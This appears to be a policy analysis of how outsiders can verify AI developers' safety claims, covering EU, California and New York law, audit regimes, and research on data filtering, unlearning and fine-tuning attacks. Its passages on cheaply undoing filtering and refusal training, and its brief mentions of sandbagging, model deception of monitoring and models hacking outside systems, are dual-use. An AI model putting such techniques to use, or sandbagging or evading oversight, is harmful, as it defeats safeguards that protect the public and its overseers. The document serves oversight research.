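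Investors may be a bigger threat to AI companies than regulators are. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American securities law lets investors sue over materially false statements in such documents. A false claim about safeguards could therefore cost the company far more than $1 million if investors lost money because of it.

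### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

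Companies that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the rules. So the Commission can already enforce the rules for Astra and Fable 5, while Anthropic has another eight months to make Claude Opus 4 comply.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. They can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently refusing access, ignoring a request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

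These powers work well for checking capability claims. If a developer said that its model couldn't plan a cyberattack, the AI Office could ask for a version without refusal training and hire a team to run its own tests. The developer couldn't choose the team or veto its conclusions. Sandbagging and poor elicitation could still distort the results, and people with the skills to run these tests are in short supply.

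Article 92 is less useful for operational claims, because it provides for access to the model and doesn't mention the records of a live service. The Commission would have to request those records under Article 91, and the company would prepare the answer. Suppose the Commission asked Anthropic how many answers and classifier verdicts it had recorded each week on every route to Claude. An honest company could still forget a route, as Anthropic forgot its contractor platforms. But the Commission can fine a company for a negligent omission, so the company has a good reason to search properly before replying.

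The Act's duties are broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Most of the leading Western developers signed at least its safety chapter in 2025, though Meta refused. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they search early and can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to test whether people can get around their safeguards, and to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. Most of these commitments concern the model and the design of its safeguards, and none of them commits companies to letting outsiders sample their ban records.

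The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which start when a company learns that its model was involved. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The deadlines don't apply to incidents the company hasn't noticed.

### Honesty laws in California and New York

American states rely more on publication and honesty. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), California's SB 53 was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures. New York passed a different law in December 2025, then rewrote it in March 2026 to follow California's closely.

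Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek penalties if the developer breaks its framework.

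The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a model and about how the developer manages that risk. The ban therefore covers claims about capabilities, such as "Our model can't help a novice release a pathogen," and claims about controls, such as "Our monitors check every conversation for such requests."

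But the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a lot of ordinary misuse. It covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a hacker directs the model through each step, the attack probably falls outside the definition, no matter how much damage it does. A false claim about stopping such hackers might still break general laws against deceptive business practices.

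The ban also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Suppose Anthropic had said, while its contractor platforms ran without classifiers, that its biological safeguards covered all uses of its models. It could have argued that it sincerely believed this, and the attorney general could have replied that a reasonable company would have checked. In the EU, a company could be fined for negligently making the same mistake in an answer to the Commission.

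The incident rules are even narrower. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A classifier that stops running for eleven months doesn't qualify if no harm follows. Anthropic therefore probably wouldn't have had to report its contractor gap in either state, although that gap showed more about the reliability of its controls than many incidents would.

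Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies the main differences between New York's and California's rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It is also creating an office with broad authority to write rules within its Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks' cybersecurity.

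New York's bill doesn't expressly give that office the power to test models or inspect logs. The office will receive regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, which outsiders usually know least about, but the companies will write them. The public won't see the summaries or the incident reports. From 2028, the office will send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with combined, anonymised information about incidents. The office could use its rulemaking authority to ask for more detail, and a rule requiring companies to report failures of their safeguards would help a lot. Such a rule might be challenged in court, because the legislature chose a narrow definition of an incident.

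An attorney general who suspects a company of lying can use ordinary investigative powers to demand documents, including the logs behind an operational claim. But getting the logs could take years, and the company might no longer have them. The New York law requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but the requirement doesn't cover records of customer traffic.

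Both laws could also be short-lived. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and it considers these two laws prime targets.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test about a month after it took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

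Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the extra safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If the allegation is true, OpenAI violated its own framework, which SB 53 had made illegal.

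OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's internal experts agreed. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

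Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since the model's less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The critics seem to have the better argument about timing, because a company that explains its rule in the document announcing a release can choose the reading that suits it. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public may never learn whether anyone with legal powers examined the evidence.

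The Midas Project could make its case using only public documents, by comparing the framework with what OpenAI published about the model. That worked because OpenAI argued that the safeguards were unnecessary rather than claiming to have them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page states that automated monitors route high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. Comparing public documents would not have revealed a week-long failure of those monitors.

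Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, noted that SB 53 requires little. A company chooses its own safety plan and can change it, but must follow it and describe it honestly. This encourages companies to write vague plans, since a precise promise is easier to break. A promise that "our monitors will check 99% of requests each month" would give outsiders and the attorney general something definite to test, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise against publishing it.

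The same critics raised a similar question in July. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to meet the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and Johnston agreed. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before development can continue. The company didn't announce its first "Critical" model until September.

### The White House Accord

In principle, the accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump goes further than the state laws, because it calls for someone outside the company to check whether the controls work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

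- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring operate as intended, and that the company fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

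The second and third layers cover operating effectiveness, which most published safety evidence leaves out. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. If a company refused to show its auditor any logs, no agency could fine it for breaking the accord.

California might be able to enforce part of the pledge indirectly. If a company wrote the outside audit into its published framework, SB 53 would require it to carry out the audit, and the attorney general could seek a penalty if it didn't. A company that wants to show it is serious about the pledge could add the audit to its framework with very little effort.

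The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

An earlier executive order is similarly light. Newsday reports that it lets the federal government spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced systems for national security risks, if the developer agrees. A month is longer than evaluators usually get and would make capability tests more reliable. But reviewers can't examine before release how controls work afterwards.

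### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

An employee may know that a monitor failed long before any regulator asks about it. SB 53 protects employees who report such problems, but only if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's law has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law.

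OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows where this protection ends. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said it dismissed them because they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

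This is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes whistleblowers. Neither the allegation nor the company's explanation shows that the information revealed a danger, or that the researchers were trying to expose one. Any AI company would want to control who receives details of unreleased models, because outside organisations can leak or lose them. The case is better evidence of the risk employees take when they talk to an outside evaluator without permission.

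SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an employee who reports a problem to a private evaluator, because private evaluators aren't on its list of recipients. Suppose an engineer discovers that a monitor was off throughout October, while the company was telling the public it ran continuously. The engineer could safely tell the attorney general, but the attorney general's staff may not know which logs to request. A specialist evaluator would know, but the engineer could lose their job for telling one. Legislators could fix this by letting the state approve certain evaluators to receive protected reports, on condition that they keep trade secrets confidential.

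Some information gets out anyway. Basu describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the White House signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But the public learns of such warnings only when someone takes the risk of disclosing them or documents reach a journalist, so a lack of leaks is weak evidence that a company's controls are working.

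### Compulsory audits of online platforms

The EU already requires outside audits of work similar to that of an AI company's enforcement team. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers duties such as responding to reports of illegal content, explaining removals to users and handling appeals. Like an AI company, a platform makes millions of decisions that outsiders can't repeat.

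Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors much stronger rights than embedded evaluators have at AI companies. The platform being audited must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. It can't pay them according to the result or hire auditors who sold it related services in the previous year. The auditors give a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion on each duty, and must explain why if they can't reach one. The platform must publish the report, with limited redactions, and respond to any recommendations. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA.

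An auditor's duty to explain why it has not given an opinion would be particularly useful for AI. An auditor might confirm that a developer closed 98% of flagged accounts within a day, but decline to give an opinion on how many dangerous requests its classifier missed. Readers would then know that the audit supported the developer's claims about closing accounts, but not its claims about the classifier.

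Platforms must also publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. No AI developer has to publish anything comparable about its misuse classifiers. Such figures can mislead, though. If a platform counts its errors mainly from successful appeals, it will find posts it wrongly removed but not illegal posts it left up. Outsiders can partly correct for this on a social network, because anyone who sees an illegal post can report it and researchers can search for more. But a chatbot's dangerous answer appears only to the person who asked for it, so an AI auditor would need to send seeded requests or read a sample of private conversations. A law modelled on the DSA would have to authorise both.

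The DSA also lets the platform choose its auditor, which creates the same commercial pressure that Brundage and colleagues worry about in AI. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors itself and charging the companies for the audits. New York's new office will recover its running costs from large developers, so it will have a way to collect the fees, but it would need clear legal authority to send auditors into companies.

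## Whether removing dangerous knowledge makes safety easier to verify

A developer could avoid much of this trouble if its model had never learned the dangerous material. A gap in the filters would matter far less if the model behind them couldn't help with a weapon anyway. The argument for removing knowledge instead of guarding it has four steps:

1. A safety claim that outsiders can't check should carry less weight than one they can.
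2. Inability after removal is a property of the model, so outsiders can test it.
3. The success of access controls depends on what the developer does over months or years, so outsiders mostly can't test it.
4. So, other things equal, a developer that removes the knowledge has the stronger public argument for safety.

The opening premise is hard to reject. Suppose a developer with working controls always says they work, and a developer with broken controls says so 90% of the time. An outsider who starts with a 50% probability that the controls work should raise it only to about 53% after hearing the claim. If the outsider instead learned that the controls had passed a test that working controls always pass and broken ones pass only 20% of the time, the probability should rise to about 83%.

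But a claim that outsiders can't check can still be true, and the threat of a fine can make it more credible. The argument also covers only what the public has reason to believe. A poorly filtered model that anyone can test may well be more dangerous than a well-guarded one that nobody can test.

### Filtering and unlearning

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which it first learns. They can also use "unlearning" to try to remove knowledge the model has already learned, which means training the finished model further so that it stops producing that knowledge.

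Unlearning mostly seems to hide knowledge rather than erase it. Fine-tuning has usually brought the knowledge back within several hundred steps, each a small update to the weights. The new training data may not need to be about the forbidden subject, since *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recovered "forgotten" content after fine-tuning on harmless data that didn't contain it. An evaluator who only asks an unlearned model questions could therefore easily conclude that the knowledge is gone when it isn't.

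Filtering has done better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on filtered and unfiltered text. Their stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, so they removed those that other models could guess from the answer choices alone.

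The filtered models knew much less about these topics and did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material.

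However, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered model did. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a passage.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage for the model could also read it themselves. That is reassuring if the model only repeats what a paper says, but less so if it can read fifty papers, identify which methods can be combined and explain them to a novice. Anyone who claims that a filtered model "can't help" therefore has to specify which documents and search tools the user has.

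### How much retraining undoes the removal

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that withstanding 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run of that length would cost about $50 in computing, and they treat this as the cost of reversing the filter. But O'Brien and colleagues reported that their models resisted the attack, so $50 is the cost of the longest attack they tried, and fully recovering the filtered knowledge might cost more.

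The text for the attack may cost more than the computing. The dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The need for expertise is a less reliable obstacle. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI agents can increasingly do the engineering for an attacker, leaving cost as almost the only obstacle.

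Results from 2026 vary a lot. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. It removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

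Maiwald and colleagues studied models that predict protein sequences, which researchers usually release with open weights. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, $80 of computing was enough to restore the lost performance. In a smaller model, performance on proteins from viruses that infect humans returned by the first checkpoint, which took at most about $2 of computing. These results are discouraging for anyone relying on the filter, although they measure prediction rather than the ability to design a dangerous virus.

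Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) tried to make the effects of filtering last longer. They regularly interrupted pretraining on filtered text to push the model towards worse predictions on some of the medical text they had removed. After filtering alone, a model with about a billion parameters needed roughly 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. With the new method it needed about 2.1 million, roughly 20 times as many, but by a standard estimate one modern GPU could still do that training in under a minute.

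The models in *Deep Ignorance* were not necessarily thousands of times more durable than these, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured how often a model answers questions correctly. A small unfiltered model also knows little medicine, so a filtered one needs to learn less to match it. The studies also differ on the effect of model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took more resources in larger models, while Glarou and Jaggi found that undoing filtering alone took slightly fewer tokens in their largest model than in their smallest. We can't extrapolate confidently from these studies to a frontier model.

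These results are disappointing, but they support the premise that people can test whether removal works. Researchers expected filtering to be durable, checked it on a modest budget, and found cases where its effects did not last.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In the largest published test of whether a model remains incapable under attack, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they acted as an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. They then rewarded it for success at biology tasks, with a web browser, and separately at 264 hacking challenges.

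In biology, the fine-tuned model scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on three of OpenAI's four tests and one point above it on the fourth. The two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold, so these comparisons were the main evidence that gpt-oss was below it too. In cybersecurity, the training barely helped. No version of gpt-oss could take over any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model didn't reach "High" in either area.

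The study provides less evidence about removal. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The halving had no obvious effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as one would expect from the results of o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues didn't put the filtered documents back, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made the model more capable. An attacker who wanted the missing knowledge would presumably try that first.

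METR, one of the outside groups that reviewed the method, says it didn't rerun the experiments or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights (METR, 2025). It read a draft, descriptions of the training data and transcripts from tests of another model, then made 17 recommendations. OpenAI would only consider changes it could make within 14 business days. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight. One recommendation led OpenAI to train the model on biology protocols with deliberate errors, which made the test harder to dismiss as a weak attack.

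METR couldn't get OpenAI to say publicly what score would count as "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but didn't share them. It also had METR remove a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft because, it said, drafts were confidential. Once OpenAI published the weights, outsiders could repeat the fine-tuning, but they couldn't check how OpenAI got from the scores to its safety claim. For outsiders to test such a claim, the developer has to publish the threshold as well as the model.

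### Permission to fine-tune

Evaluators have reason to fine-tune a closed model even though its customers usually can't change its weights. An unlearned model and a filtered one can give equally poor answers to the same question, but only the unlearned one still contains the knowledge. Fine-tuning helps tell them apart. It also shows what a thief could do with the weights, and makes it harder for a model to score below its real ability on a test.

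An evaluator can train a closed model on hazardous text only if the developer allows it and exempts the evaluator from its usual rules. If the developer runs the training instead, the evaluator has to trust that the developer made a serious attempt. Even after a good test, outsiders need some assurance that customers get the model the evaluator tested. For a closed service, that is again a claim about the developer's conduct, though attestation might eventually help.

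When a model's weights are open, outsiders can test whether dangerous knowledge has been removed and publish the results without relying on the developer or asking anyone to approve their access. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. The testers fine-tuned the model on such viruses and examined its internal activity. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* concludes that harmful knowledge may persist inside the model and that common techniques can recover it.

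But a test of gpt-oss as thorough as OpenAI's could cost over a million dollars, and a better attack might succeed where OpenAI's failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessments of open-weight models should consider malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

Developers could partly get around this by making narrower claims. For example, two rival teams could check in a week whether a model answers fewer than 40% of a given set of questions after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of specified papers. That result is further from what the public wants to know than the claim that nobody can make the model useful for building a weapon, but the broader claim is impossible to confirm.

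### Whether access controls are really so hard to test

Defenders of access controls can object that outsiders already test them all the time, through repeated prompts, covert accounts and bounties. If a developer let auditors send test requests through every access route and check a sample of its ban records, the auditors could test much of what those methods miss.

This is a good objection to the word "can't". Most obstacles to testing access controls are choices by developers or gaps in the law. Companies and governments could remove them, but mostly haven't. The objection doesn't apply much to the share of real misuse that the controls miss, which even the developer can only estimate. So the premise is roughly right about what outsiders can establish today, but a law giving auditors the right to inspect logs would weaken it considerably.

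Developers can also repair access controls, an advantage the argument leaves out. When researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic deployed a new classifier for every customer within three weeks. If somebody restores the missing knowledge to an open-weight model, the developer can't recall the copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that once a maliciously fine-tuned version exists, people can pass it on. Later users don't need the skill or money that the first attacker needed.

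However, repairing access controls makes them harder to verify, because each new classifier makes the previous test less relevant. A developer with good access controls may be safer because it keeps changing the controls that outsiders are trying to check.

### Stolen weights

Anyone who steals the weights can bypass all access controls, so every safety argument based on those controls has the hidden premise that no one has stolen them. That premise is itself an operational claim, and outsiders can't test it by sending requests to the model. Companies also have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret, and they may not know that a theft has happened.

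In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman compared the companies' statements about security. Anthropic said it was well protected against organised criminals, but its standard excluded insiders who had access to the systems handling the weights or could request it. It had added that exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. Stein-Perlman thought the exclusion mattered a lot, since many attackers could hack an insider. OpenAI didn't say which kinds of attackers it could stop. xAI said it could stop a motivated attacker not backed by a state, which Stein-Perlman found very implausible.

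The companies' security may have improved since then. But Stein-Perlman also argues that even if extremists can't steal the weights, a more sophisticated thief could, and might then sell them, publish them or store them carelessly.

If a model is stolen, filtering dangerous knowledge out of its training data offers more protection than leaving it in, because the thief still has to find the missing text and train the model on it. The results above suggest that this training could require few resources, so filtering may delay a capable group rather than stop it.

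### What removal gives up

The conclusion holds only if other things are equal, and often they aren't. Knowledge that helps someone build a weapon also helps people make vaccines. Rathi and Radford's token filtering slightly reduced their models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to the medical knowledge they were removing, but had no noticeable effect on other subjects. This loss is fairly small, but it could be larger for a frontier model that scientists use for difficult research, and standard tests might not reveal it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that filtering huge datasets is expensive and error-prone.

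Filtering seems to work best on broad fields of factual knowledge, because a model can't easily guess facts it has never read. Hacking is a much harder case because it depends heavily on general skills such as writing code, using tools and persisting with a plan. Wallace and colleagues found that when gpt-oss failed at hacking, the cause was usually poor time management, clumsy tool use or giving up too soon, rather than missing knowledge of cybersecurity. A developer that fixes those faults to improve a model's programming will probably also improve its hacking. Even with every paper on cyberattacks filtered out of its training data, a model could still find flaws by reading code carefully.

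A filtered model also can't help a vetted virologist who needs the missing knowledge. The developer could train a second model without the filter, but at the frontier this would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called GRAM, which adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. The virology module learns from all the virology papers in the training data, while the rest of the model learns from only some of them or, in the simplest version, none. The developer can then delete the module from the public model and keep it in the one for approved laboratories. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

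The method also deals with some of the dangerous text that any filter will mislabel. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the idea, found that unlabeled dangerous examples still mostly changed the part of the model set aside for dangerous material. Deleting that part removes some of what the filter missed.

In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data. It also held up about as well against fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. However, that fine-tuning used only about 500,000 tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attacker to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company hasn't used the method in any Claude model and may never use it, and that some abilities may be too entangled with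 general knowledge for any method to separate. The experiments included a cybersecurity module, but they measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether it could break into computer systems.

Modules would also bring back some of the verification problem. If the developer keeps the virology module for approved users, outsiders have to check who those users are and whether anyone else can access that version. Anyone who steals the complete weights also gets every module.

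O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could also serve approved users by letting them connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive papers. This relies on a weakness of filtering, which is that filtered models can still use information in a prompt. The developer would then have to protect a database instead of a second model, and outsiders would have similar questions about who could use the database.

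### When to use removal, access controls or both

The case for removal is strongest for biological weapons, where much of the danger comes from specialised knowledge that few ordinary customers need, and for open-weight models, because the developer cannot ban accounts or monitor conversations after release. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a setting had switched off the classifiers. That gap would have mattered much less if the model had lacked the most dangerous knowledge.

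For hacking, access controls look better than removal. Removing the knowledge may be impossible without making the model a worse programmer, and the people who defend computer systems need the same skills as the people who attack them. With access controls, a developer can give those skills to a hospital's security team, watch how the team uses them, and withdraw access if the account starts attacking other people's systems. The developer can also change the controls later, as Anthropic did when it decided that Fable 5 was blocking too many harmless biology questions, whereas a developer that had filtered the training data would have had to train the model again.

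In biology, a closed-model developer has good reasons to use both filtering and classifiers, because they fail in different ways. Filtering does little when a user pastes in a dangerous paper, but a classifier can screen the paper too. If the classifier misses a disguised question, a filtered model may still lack the knowledge to answer it. Ordinary customers also can't run the inexpensive fine-tuning attacks that undo filtering unless the developer offers fine-tuning or somebody steals the weights.

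Removing dangerous knowledge from the public version of a model and restricting access to the full version could also make the remaining access controls much easier to audit. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, but only 200 approved laboratories can use the version that knows advanced virology, and together they send it 5,000 requests a day. Outside evaluators with permission to fine-tune the public version could test it for the missing knowledge. An auditor could check how the developer approved each laboratory and, if the laboratories agreed, have all 5,000 daily requests reviewed, instead of looking for a handful of dangerous requests among 10 million. The auditor would still have to establish that nobody could reach the full version another way, and that nobody had copied it.
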